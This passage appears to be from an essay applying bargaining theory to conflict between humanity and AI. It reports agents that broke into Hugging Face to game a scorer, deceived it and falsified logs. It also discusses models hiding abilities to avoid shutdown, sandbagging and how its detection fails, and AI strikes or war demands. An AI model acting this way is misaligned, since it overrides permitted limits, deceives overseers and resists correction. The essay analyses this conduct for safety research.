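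Some researchers are more optimistic about fully explaining models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that models looked hopelessly tangled largely because early ones had design flaws and the tools for studying them were weak. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, people who knew what each neuron responds to would not immediately know what the whole model would do if it had an army or were offered half the prize.

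### What people knew during the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These findings and OpenAI's own technical report show that people knew much more about the break-in afterwards than at the time.

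OpenAI had early warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using an internal software store to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, a second alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the store. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests two days later. The incident responders did not yet realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

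The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI, which had built the agents, did not learn of this for about a week. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, and it connected the two events the next day.

The investigators later reconstructed much of what happened from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible exercises and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task,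 but they thought it would help the group.

The agents had written most of this down, so some of humanity's ignorance in July came from not looking. They planned openly in their reasoning to deceive the automatic scorer, and seemed not to expect that anyone would use the reasoning against them. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. OpenAI says its monitor for such reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) therefore argues that the incident does not show that monitoring fails. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations either.

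Other gaps remained after the investigation. The investigators could not question the main model, an unreleased research system, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, and although every case the investigators found was a small test, they could not rule out more skilful falsification. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had given a misleading account.

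The attacking agents were badly informed too. After reading a published paper about the exercises, they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Before the attack, most of the activity on their message board was about how to get round this check. OpenAI had never switched it on, so the agents could have cheated successfully with answers they already had.

More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack soon after it began. An observer who knew that the board existed and what the agents wanted might have predicted their next step fairly easily. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed much less. METR believes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, so such tests may also understate how strong an AI is.

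### Copying and rerunning the opponent

AI developers routinely copy a model, put the copies through a crisis, erase their memories and start again. No state has ever let an enemy do this to its leaders. In the *AuditBench* experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues investigated each of 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The models never remembered earlier investigations. The investigator could also force a model to begin an answer with particular words, which no interrogator can do to a person.

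A developer can also replay a model's actions with one fact changed to find out what caused them, as Anthropic did with the Claude incidents. Historians can't do this with the cabinet decisions of July 1914. Developers can test copies of a model too, as if Russia in 1903 had been able to copy a few Japanese regiments and test their quality in exercises instead of relying on Japan's claims.

This access makes an AI easier to study than any human adversary, and probably easier to predict in situations like those its developers can stage. But some of the access depends on the AI still being under human control. A developer can retrain a model to bring out its hidden abilities while it runs on the developer's own computers. A model that has escaped or copied itself elsewhere may keep learning and changing, so that the developer's copy becomes less and less like it. Rerunning a copy is also less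 informative if the copy behaves differently when it suspects a test.

The advantage is therefore likely to be greatest before a conflict, when humanity is deciding whether to deploy an AI or offer it a deal. It will probably be smaller in a war with an AI that has already left its developer's control, which is when the war payoffs in Goldstein's argument matter most.

### Whether the AI knows more than its makers

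What people don't know about an AI is private information only if the AI knows it. In the running example, suppose the AI is as unsure as humanity whether it is strong or weak, and both put q at 0.5. The AI then expects to win half the time and values war at 0.4. If humanity offers 0.4, the AI accepts, and there is no war. Humanity can avoid war in the same way for any q that both sides share.

Some evidence suggests that models know things about themselves. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models often admitted their hidden behaviours when asked, which suggests they were aware of them. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models may not have clearly understood that they were sandbagging, because the researchers had trained the underperformance into them directly. If so, those models had an ability that neither they nor their auditors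 knew about.

An AI can't judge its strength in a war from knowledge of its own habits alone, because that strength also depends on how well many copies would cooperate and on human defences, which it may misjudge. The agents in the July attack discovered how well they could cooperate only by trying. An AI therefore probably has more private information about its goals than about its chance of winning. This weakens the case for the running example, in which the AI knows exactly how likely it is to win, and makes it more plausible that the AI knows only how much a war would hurt it.

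### Who counts as humanity

People also differ in how much they know about the same AI. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only, because they doubt that anyone can make them safe to release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It would also give outsiders fewer chances to test the model.

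Outside researchers can download an open model such as Llama and examine it as closely as they like. To study a company's private models, they depend on what the company shares. OpenAI invited the METR investigators in and gave them more data when they asked, but it also set the dates the investigation covered and removed some details about how it trained the main model. The investigators say they were aware while drafting that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

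Information about an AI can also fail to reach a company's leaders. OpenAI's responders had linked the June alarm to agents passing messages, but the leaders responsible for such incidents were unaware of it in early July. An AI that dealt with those leaders would have faced opponents who knew less than their own staff.

Suppose, in the running example, that a developer knows its AI is strong, but the government, which makes the final offer, is confident the AI is weak. The government offers 0.3, the AI refuses, and the two sides go to war even though some humans knew the AI was strong. The developer could warn the government beforehand, but the government might not believe it, because a company that sells AI has an interest in making its models sound powerful.

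## An uninformed humanity makes a final offer

The evidence does not settle how well an AI would know its own strength. The running example assumes that the AI knows it exactly, while humanity knows only that the AI is strong with probability q. Suppose humanity makes a single final offer, and the AI either accepts it or goes to war. Humanity is most likely to be able to hold the AI to a single offer early on, while the AI still runs on its developer's computers and people are deciding whether to deploy it.

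This is screening, because strong and weak AIs may respond differently to the same offer. But humanity learns the response only after committing to the offer, so it can discover that the AI is strong only by starting a war.

### A safe offer and a gamble

Humanity has only two offers to consider, 0.5 and 0.3. Both types of AI accept 0.5, which leaves humanity with 0.5. Only a weak AI accepts 0.3, which leaves humanity with 0.7. A strong AI refuses 0.3 and fights, and humanity expects 0.3 from that war. An offer between 0.3 and 0.5 gives a weak AI more than it needs to accept, and a strong AI still refuses it. An offer above 0.5 gives away more than peace requires, and an offer below 0.3 leads to war with both types.

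A weak AI expects only 0.3 from fighting, so the safe offer of 0.5 gives it 0.2 more than humanity would have offered if it had known the AI was weak. Economists call this extra share an information rent.

The low offer gives humanity 0.7 with probability 1 − q and 0.3 with probability q, an average of 0.7 − 0.4q. This average is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.5.

| Chance that the AI is strong (q) | Humanity's average payoff if it offers 0.3 | Humanity's payoff if it offers 0.5 | Better offer | Chance of war |
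|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 45% |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0% |

The chance of war equals q until q reaches one half, and then it drops to zero. War is therefore most likely when humanity thinks the AI is slightly more likely to be weak than strong. If humanity becomes a little more worried that the AI is strong, it offers enough to avoid war. The political scientist Sechser draws the same conclusion about states that make threats in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Their demands are more likely to succeed against an opponent they believe is determined, because they ask such an opponent for less.

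The figures in the table also assume that humanity's belief is accurate. If half of such AIs are strong but humanity puts q at 0.1, humanity offers 0.3 and the true chance of war is 50%. Such mistakes are easy to make if an AI's capabilities are as hard to measure as Goldstein argues.

Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's attempt to get territory from Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted land and bases to protect Leningrad, but he also wanted to avoid a war that would distract him from Germany. His negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would give up, once pointing to places on a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated some demands but chose to fight rather than accept less than he wanted. The Soviet Union won more territory than it had asked for, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

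### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of one half comes from comparing two possible mistakes. Let D be the difference between the two types' war payoffs, and let C be the total value that war destroys. Both are 0.2 in the example. If humanity makes the safe offer and the AI is weak, humanity concedes D more than necessary. If humanity makes the low offer and the AI is strong, they go to war and lose C in total. Humanity bears this whole loss, because a strong AI gets 0.5 whether it fights or accepts the safe offer.

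The gamble is better when the overpayment it avoids is worth more on average than the war it risks:

(1 − q) × D > q × C

Rearranging this gives the general rule that humanity gambles when q is below D/(D + C).

In 1995, Fearon described this trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war, and Leventoğlu derived the threshold for both kinds of secret. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the same trade-off for AI agents that bargain with one another.

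Humanity is more willing to risk war when war is less destructive. Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.1. A strong AI now expects 0.55 from fighting and a weak one 0.35, so D is still 0.2, but C has fallen to 0.1. The threshold rises from 1/2 to 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. When q is 0.6, humanity would previously have made an offer that ensured peace, but it now accepts a 60% chance of war. If every value of q were equally likely, the average chance of war would rise from 12.5% to about 22%.

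Sechser infers that powerful states' threats should fail more often, because war harms these states less and so they take bigger risks. His evidence is mixed. States with an advantage in nuclear weapons do tend to fail more often. But he also reports that threats were less likely to succeed when the target was the stronger side, in 210 cases between 1918 and 2001, which fits the usual view that power helps.

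The rule also holds if the AI's secret is its cost of war instead of its strength, with C as the total cost of fighting the tougher type. In the earlier example of a secret cost, where the AI expected either 0.4 or 0.2 from an evenly matched war, D and C are both 0.2, so the threshold is again one half. This makes the result more useful for AI, which probably knows more about how much a war would hurt it than about who would win.

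### Whether humanity could do better than a single offer

Humanity could instead ask the AI whether it is strong or weak. It could give 0.5 to an AI that claims to be strong, but only after running some risk of war to discourage weak AIs from lying. An AI that admits to being weak would then have to receive enough to make honesty worthwhile.

Let a be the chance of war after the AI claims to be strong. A weak AI that lied would get 0.3 with probability a and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.5 − 0.2a on average, so humanity has to give it that much to tell the truth. Humanity's own average payoff is then 0.5 + 0.2a(1 − 2q). If q is below one half, this rises with a, so humanity does best by making war certain after a claim of strength, which gives the same result as the low offer. If q is above one half, humanity does best with no risk of war, which gives the same result as the safe offer.

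Leventoğlu proves that no procedure gives an uninformed party more than a final offer does, as long as that party can dictate the rules and the other side can always choose war. A peaceful procedure may well exist, but a party that can dictate the rules may prefer one that risks war. Sechser points out that real negotiations seldom follow such strict rules, since the other side can make a counter-offer. He adds that changing the rules can alter a model's predictions.

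### Who concedes, and who gains from the secret

When q is above one half, humanity concedes and offers every AI the share it would offer a strong one, so a weak AI gets more than it would expect from a war. When q is below one half, a weak AI concedes and settles for what it would expect from a war. A strong AI gets 0.5 in either case, so it never benefits from keeping its strength secret.

By not knowing the AI's type, humanity loses an average of 0.2q when q is below one half, and war destroys this amount. When q is above one half, the average loss is 0.2(1 − q), which goes to weak AIs. The loss reaches its maximum of 0.1 when q is one half.

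Humanity's transparency does not hurt it here, because the AI compares the offer with its own war payoff, and knowing humanity's cost of war does not change that comparison. If humanity's cost were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and humanity would make the safe offer more often. But the AI would answer every offer the same way, whether or not it knew humanity's cost. Leventoğlu likewise finds that the result is the same whether the proposer's cost of war is public or secret. If the AI could make the final demand, it could use its knowledge of humanity's cost to decide how much to ask for.

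This argument does not cover hidden defences that would make humanity more likely to win. The AI's own war payoff would depend on them, so the AI might try to infer them from humanity's offer. Leventoğlu expects that when both sides know something about who would win, war could result either from a gamble or from an attempt to signal strength, but leaves the proof to future research.

People may also offer an AI less than this calculation recommends. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players proposed how to divide points within a group. When human players faced one opponent labelled as human and one labelled as AI, their first proposals gave the "human" an average of 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. The opponents in that game could not start a war, so the players had less reason to be careful. But if people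 also favoured humans over AIs in a crisis, humanity would make risky offers even when q was above one half. An AI might also refuse a share it considered unfair, as people often do in such games, which would make low offers even riskier.

### Whether more uncertainty means more war

Whether more uncertainty raises the risk of war depends partly on what "more uncertainty" means. Humanity is most uncertain about the AI's type when q is one half. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 makes humanity less sure and increases the chance of war from 10% to 40%. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 also makes humanity less sure, but the chance of war stays at zero.

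Uncertainty can also mean a wider gap between the types. Suppose a strong AI wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. D is then 0.4 and the threshold rises to 2/3. If q is 0.6, humanity would have made the safe offer in the original example, but it now prefers a gamble with a 60% chance of war. The safe offer is now larger, since a strong AI demands 0.6.

All of this assumes that the AI knows its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), the side that receives the offer can choose to spend resources to learn its strength in secret before the offer arrives. States do this through secret exercises and weapons tests. An AI might do it by trying out attacks or testing how well its copies cooperate.

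The running example shows why an AI would want to learn how strong it is. If q is one half and neither side knows the AI's type, humanity offers the 0.4 that the AI expects from a war. The AI is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost any news about its strength would decide its choice. If it learned that it was strong, it would fight and expect 0.5 instead of 0.4. If it learned that it was weak, it would accept the 0.4. Learning is therefore worth 0.05 to it on average. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that, in general, the best offer to an ignorant opponent also gives it the strongest reason to learn.

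But if humanity expects the AI to learn and offers 0.5 to be safe, the AI will accept the offer whatever it discovers, so it has no reason to spend resources on learning. When learning takes a moderate amount of resources, neither the expectation that the AI will learn nor the expectation that it won't is stable. The AI then learns only some of the time, and humanity cannot tell whether it has.

Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely in this middle range. In their model, strength can take any value within a range. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, and a war costs each side 0.1. Their formulas give a 33% chance of war when learning costs the AI less than about 0.017. The chance rises to about 43% as the cost of learning approaches 0.0375. Above that, the AI never learns and there is no war. In the middle range, a higher cost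 makes the AI learn less often, which reduces the risk of war, but humanity also lowers its offer, which raises the risk by more. A developer that made secret self-testing harder for its AI could therefore raise the risk of war before reducing it.

When the AI's strength is very uncertain compared with the losses from war, humanity's best offer to an informed AI is lower than its best offer to an ignorant one, because humanity gives up on satisfying the strongest types. If humanity makes this low offer to an AI that has not learned its strength, the AI refuses, and they fight a war that a slightly higher offer would have prevented. Learning can reduce the risk of war here, because an AI that discovers it is weak will accept the low offer.

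Greater uncertainty can bring more peace, because it gives the AI more reason to learn, and some of the AIs that learn will find that they should accept the offer. Gibilisco and colleagues show that this requires high uncertainty and a moderate cost of learning, and that enough of the uncertainty must be about the AI's own cost of war. If the uncertainty is only about who would win, increasing it never reduces the chance of war.

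The exception may have little bearing on humanity and AI. The formulas imply that it can arise only if some possible types of AI would gain so much from the act of fighting that war would give the two sides a higher combined payoff than any deal. If every possible war would leave the two sides worse off overall, as the bargaining model normally assumes, then more uncertainty about the AI's war payoff never makes war less likely in this model.

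### Whether humanity could test the AI first

A perfect test would let humanity offer a strong AI 0.5 and a weak one 0.3, with no war and no information rent. An imperfect test would also raise humanity's average payoff, but it could make war more likely.

Suppose q is 0.6. Without a test, humanity makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose humanity has a test that identifies 60% of strong AIs and never mistakes a weak one for strong. If the test finds nothing, q falls to 0.375, which is below the threshold, so humanity offers 0.3. The test misses 40% of strong AIs, so the overall chance of war is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Humanity still prefers to use the test because its average payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. If q had started at 0.4, humanity would have gambled even without the test, and using it would have reduced the chance of war from 40% to 16%.

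How an AI behaves in a test depends on what humanity will do with the result. In the running example, humanity offers more to an AI it believes is strong. A weak AI would like to appear strong, but high scores are hard to fake, and a strong AI has nothing to gain by hiding its strength. Fearon notes that states may have reasons to exaggerate their strength or to conceal it, for example because revealing it would make them more vulnerable. Similarly, a strong AI has a reason to hide its strength if people shut down any AI that proves too capable.

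Mohseni analyses this second situation. In the model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned, meaning it cares about human welfare, or misaligned. A capable AI can show its ability in a test or hide it, which lowers its payoff, and the testers detect some of the AIs that hide. People see the result and decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue. They would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, because the harm from a misaligned one outweighs the benefit from an aligned one.

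Under certain conditions, every capable AI hides its ability, whatever its aims. If people halt every AI that shows high ability, a capable AI can continue only if people think it is weak. A misaligned AI hides to pursue its own goals, while an aligned AI does so because it also values continuing and knows that people would benefit from its continuing. Concealment is then no evidence of misalignment. If half of all capable AIs are misaligned, half of those caught hiding are misaligned too.

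To see how much this harms humanity, suppose that 30% of AIs are highly capable and half of these are misaligned. People gain 1 if they continue with a weak AI or an aligned capable one, and lose 3 if they continue with a misaligned capable one. Testers catch half of the AIs that hide. If every AI were honest, people would continue only with the weak ones and gain 0.7 on average. When capable AIs hide, the average gain falls to 0.55.

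Mohseni concludes that testing does not reveal capability in this situation, but that is strictly true only if testers never catch an AI hiding its abilities. In this example, a low score is useful because it lowers the probability that an AI is highly capable from 30% to about 18%, though people still let some dangerous AIs continue.

The result depends on several conditions, and the evidence for them varies.

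**The AI must lose less by hiding than it expects to gain.** The expected gain is the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. In an experiment summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models were told to reach particular scores on a general-knowledge test, including scores below their usual level. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions could underperform more readily. This suggests that hiding gets easier as models improve, but these models were following instructions and had no stake in the result.

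**Detection must be unreliable.** *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that detectors that read a model's internal activity vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. But detection in Mohseni's model requires only that people see the AI's true ability, not that they know it was hiding it. Training the AI on worked answers can reveal its ability on tasks that people can already solve, so detection is likely to be weakest for abilities beyond those of any person or trusted model. Those abilities may matter most in a war.

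**The argument requires that people halt AIs for being capable.** At present, companies mostly release and sell models that score well instead of halting them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to raise their scores. This could change if companies or governments start to hold back the strongest models, and a model that had read about such a policy could respond to it.

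**The result holds only if aligned and misaligned AIs both find hiding worthwhile.** An aligned AI might also care about honesty, or accept that people should decide whether it continues even when it disagrees with them. It would then show its ability while a misaligned AI hid, so concealment would be evidence of misalignment. Developers can try to train for these traits, so whether the result holds depends partly on them.

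**Hiding works reliably only if highly capable AIs are not too common.** In the numerical example, they can make up at most two thirds of all AIs. Above that, people would no longer trust a low score enough to continue. The result therefore fits a period when highly capable AIs are still fairly unusual better than one when most are highly capable.

Mohseni recommends that people not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone. They could also look for evidence about its goals, or offer better terms to an AI that reveals its strength. The second approach would restore the incentives of the running example, but only if the AI believed that people would keep their word after learning how dangerous it was.

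## An informed AI makes the demand

Now suppose the AI makes the single final proposal. It demands a share of the prize, and humanity either accepts the rest or goes to war. An AI might be able to do this once it has left its developer's computers, or once people depend on its work. Goldstein imagines that AI systems might first act together by going on strike at the companies that use them, and strikes usually come with demands.

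When the AI makes the demand, its knowledge of humanity becomes useful because it has to work out how little humanity will accept. The AI had no use for that knowledge when humanity made the offer.

### When only the AI's cost of war is secret

Suppose both sides know that each has an even chance of winning. War costs humanity 0.1, which is public. It costs the AI either 0.1 or 0.3, and only the AI knows which. Humanity expects 0.4 from a war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6. The AI expects 0.4 or 0.2 from a war, depending on its cost, so both types prefer a settlement that gives them 0.6. Both types demand 0.6, humanity accepts and keeps 0.4, and there is no war.

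Humanity does not know how much the AI would lose by fighting. When humanity made the offer, this could cause a war, because humanity had to guess how little the AI would accept. When the AI makes the demand, neither side has to guess, and humanity can answer without knowing the AI's losses because they do not affect what humanity would get from fighting. But humanity gets only 0.4, whereas it would average at least 0.6 if it made the offer.

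That difference comes from who makes the proposal. To see what transparency does, suppose the AI still makes the proposal, but only humanity knows its own cost of war. That cost is 0.1 with probability r and 0.3 otherwise, and the AI's cost is 0.1. Humanity accepts a demand of 0.6 in either case. A demand of 0.8 leaves humanity 0.2, which it accepts only if its cost is 0.3. If its cost is 0.1, it fights, and the AI's expected payoff is 0.4.

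The AI now faces the same kind of gamble humanity faced before. The high demand is worth 0.8 − 0.4r on average, which is more than 0.6 when r is below one half.

| | AI knows humanity's cost | AI does not know, r below 0.5 | AI does not know, r above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's demand | 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the cost | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of war | 0 | r | 0 |
| Humanity's payoff if its cost is 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
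| Humanity's payoff if its cost is 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Transparency can lower the risk of war and can worsen humanity's terms, but with only two possible costs it never does both at once. When r is below one half, transparency prevents wars, but the AI keeps everything saved by avoiding them. When r is above one half, there would have been no war anyway, and humanity loses the information rent it would have received when its cost was high.

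With a range of possible costs, both effects occur at once. Suppose humanity's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. An AI that cannot observe this cost does best by demanding 0.65, which leads to war 37.5% of the time and leaves humanity with about 0.38 on average. If the AI can observe the cost, there is no war and humanity gets 0.30 on average.

*An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) shows a similar trade-off in lawsuits. In its model, an injured plaintiff demands a settlement from a defendant who privately knows how negligent he was. A rule that forces the defendant to reveal this makes trials less likely and helps plaintiffs. It harms defendants, because those with weak cases can no longer pass for those with strong ones, and those with strong cases gain nothing. Because the defendant's secret affects what both sides would get at trial, the result may apply to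 humanity's hidden defences, probably its most important secrets, as well as to its cost of war.

The peaceful outcome also requires the AI to judge correctly what humanity will accept. A demand of 0.6 leaves humanity indifferent between accepting and fighting. If the AI thought humanity's cost of fighting was 0.15 when it was really 0.1, it would demand 0.65 and humanity would refuse. An AI that expected people to be more rational than they are, as current models tend to, could make the same kind of mistake. It could protect itself by demanding a little less.

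### When the AI's strength is secret

In the running example, the secret is the AI's strength. If humanity knew the AI's type, it would accept a demand of 0.7 from a strong AI and 0.5 from a weak one.

A weak AI would like to pass for a strong one and get 0.7. If humanity accepted every demand of 0.7, every AI would make it, and humanity would always get 0.3. Humanity would do better to fight, since war against an AI of unknown type gives it 0.5 − 0.2q on average. It therefore has to refuse the high demand often enough that weak AIs do not gain by making it.

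Let α be the chance that humanity refuses a demand of 0.7. A weak AI that makes this demand gets 0.7 if humanity accepts and expects 0.3 if humanity fights. It can get 0.5 for certain by demanding 0.5. Bluffing is worth no more than honesty when

0.7(1 − α) + 0.3α = 0.5

which gives α = 0.5. A strong AI expects 0.5 from a war, so the same demand is worth 0.6 to it on average, and it prefers this to a safe 0.5. Weak AIs therefore demand 0.5 and humanity accepts. Strong AIs demand 0.7 and humanity refuses half the time. The overall chance of war is q/2.

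Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because each type reveals itself by making a different demand. In general, humanity has to refuse with probability D/(D + C), where D is again the difference between the types' war payoffs and C is the total value that war destroys. A weak AI gains D if its bluff succeeds and loses C if it fails. If war becomes less destructive, a failed bluff harms the AI less, so humanity has to refuse more often.

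Humanity's willingness to refuse looks fragile in this equilibrium. Once humanity hears a demand of 0.7, it knows the AI is strong and expects 0.3 whether it accepts or fights. It has no particular reason to refuse, yet weak AIs stay honest only because it sometimes does. Sobel derives the same refusal rate for lawsuits, building on a model from Reinganum and Wilde's *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (1986), and offers a partial explanation for the refusals. If plaintiffs could name only certain round sums, a few with weak cases would bluff, which would give defendants a reason to refuse some high demands. As the permitted sums get closer together, the share of bluffers shrinks towards zero.

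Sobel also compares this with the standard example of signalling, in which able workers get degrees to show employers their ability. Getting a degree takes effort however employers respond, whereas a high demand hurts the AI only if humanity refuses it. A high demand can therefore reveal strength only if there is a real chance of war. Humanity's refusals also have to be hard to predict, because a weak AI that could foresee when humanity would accept would demand 0.7 on exactly those occasions.

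### When every AI makes the same demand

A strong AI would get 0.7 if humanity knew its type, so the risk of war reduces its payoff by 0.1 on average. It can avoid this risk by making a more moderate demand that weak AIs make too. Humanity then learns nothing from the demand and still expects 0.5 − 0.2q from a war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.5 + 0.2q. This is a pooling equilibrium without war.

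Weak AIs always prefer pooling, since they get more than 0.5. A strong AI prefers it when 0.5 + 0.2q is more than 0.6, or when q is above one half. The threshold is the same when humanity makes the offer, and in both cases the general formula is D/(D + C).

Leventoğlu proves in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (2022) that these are the best outcomes the informed side can get if it can dictate the procedure. Below the threshold, the types separate and some strong AIs end up at war, and above it they pool. The table compares these outcomes with those when humanity makes the offer.

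| Chance that the AI is strong (q) | Chance of war if humanity offers | Chance of war if the AI demands | Humanity's average payoff if it offers | Humanity's average payoff if the AI demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 22.5% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

When q is 0.25, letting the AI make the demand halves the chance of war but reduces humanity's average payoff from 0.60 to 0.45. The chance of war falls more when war is more destructive. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, humanity would have to refuse only a quarter of strong AIs' demands.

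When the AI makes the demand, humanity's average payoff is always 0.5 − 0.2q. The average would be the same if humanity knew every AI's type, so in this model humanity loses nothing from the AI's secrecy. Strong AIs do lose from it, because they either risk war or settle for less than 0.7.

The peaceful results for high values of q depend on how humanity would interpret an unexpected demand. Suppose q is 0.6 and every AI demands 0.62, but one demands 0.65. A refusal would harm a strong AI less than a weak one, so humanity might conclude that this AI is strong and accept. All strong AIs would then ask for more, and the AIs would no longer all make the same demand. Sobel assumes that people reason this way, which rules out pooling. That leaves only the separating equilibrium, where the chance of war is q/2 even when q is above one half. At q = 0.9, it is 45% instead of zero.

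This disagreement affects whose proposals look safer. If every value of q were equally likely, the average chance of war would be 12.5% when humanity makes the offer. When the AI makes the demand, it would be about 6% if strong and weak AIs pool above the threshold, as Leventoğlu expects, and 25% if they never pool. Sobel's assumption seems more natural for a first encounter, because pooling requires humanity not to take an unusually bold demand as a sign of strength. But Sobel warns that most of the model's results depend on its details, especially on who has the last word. The model therefore doesn't establish that an AI's demands would be safer than humanity's offers when the AI's strength is secret.

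### War as a signal of strength

When humanity makes the offer, war starts because humanity gambles that the AI is weak. An AI that knows its own strength doesn't have to gamble when it makes the demand, because it knows what a war would be worth to both sides. Leventoğlu therefore concludes that the cause of war depends on which side has the private information if that information is about who would win, but not if it is only about a cost of war.

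A strong AI in this position accepts a risk of war to show that it is not weak. If humanity refuses its demand, it still expects 0.5, as much as the safe demand would have given it. A weak AI would not take the risk, because it expects only 0.3 if humanity refuses. Taking the risk is therefore evidence of strength, but it sometimes leads to war. In an earlier draft, Leventoğlu described this as a new explanation of how private information causes war.

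Who makes the offer also matters when both sides have private information. Daughety and Reinganum's *Settlement Negotiations with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* models a lawsuit in which the plaintiff knows the damage and the defendant knows how likely the court is to find him liable. Having the defendant rather than the plaintiff propose the settlement generally changes how often they go to trial, even though the model treats the two sides almost symmetrically.

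War could also result from bluffing. Suppose q is 0.25 and a third of weak AIs make the same high demand as strong ones. Half of the AIs making that demand are then weak, so humanity accepts no more than 0.6, and it has to refuse a demand of 0.6 a third of the time to discourage further bluffing. The chance of war rises from 12.5% to about 17%. Leventoğlu shows that this can be an equilibrium if the rules allow only a single final demand. But a strong AI would then average about 0.57 instead of 0.6, so it would not choose this outcome if it could dictate the procedure.

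Diplomats draw conclusions from the size of a demand. In 1859, Austria demanded that Piedmont, which was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, demobilise its army. Austria refused a proposed compromise in which it would have pulled its own troops back from the border in return. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) argues that this refusal conveyed information about when Austria would go to war. The British ambassador to Austria concluded that he had "not the smallest hope" of an agreement.

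Austria went to war that spring and lost. Its demand was good evidence that it was willing to fight, but not that it would win. An AI's demand might mislead in the same way, because an AI can signal only its own estimate of its strength, which may be wrong.

### Whether the AI could prove its strength

If a strong AI could prove its strength, it would not need to risk a war to be believed. In what economists call verifiable disclosure, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that the possibility of such proof can lead the informed party to reveal all its private information.

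Suppose an AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and the AI makes the demand. If no AI offers proof, humanity expects the AI to win half the time and accepts demands of up to 0.6. The strongest AIs can do better by proving their strength and demanding 0.7. Humanity then knows that a silent AI's chance is either 0.4 or 0.5, and accepts demands of at most 0.55 from it. An AI with a 0.5 chance now gains by proving its strength, because it can then demand 0.6. Only the weakest AIs have no reason to offer proof, so humanity can infer that a silent AI is one of them.

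Economists call this process unravelling. In the running example, it would end the risk of war and raise a strong AI's average payoff to 0.7. Humanity would still average 0.5 − 0.2q, so the whole benefit of avoiding war would go to strong AIs.

Unravelling is much less reliable when humanity makes the offer. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a price. If she does, the seller charges her that amount. Similarly, if an AI proved it was strong, humanity would offer it 0.5, which it could get from a war anyway. The AI has no reason to offer proof, so its silence does not show that it is weak. Ali and colleagues find that a very wide range of outcomes is then possible, from full disclosure to none.

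Humanity could encourage disclosure by promising more than 0.5 to any AI that proves it is strong. When q is 0.25, humanity could promise up to 0.7 and do no worse than by gambling on a low offer. But the AI would have to trust the promise, and it has good reasons to doubt what people tell it.

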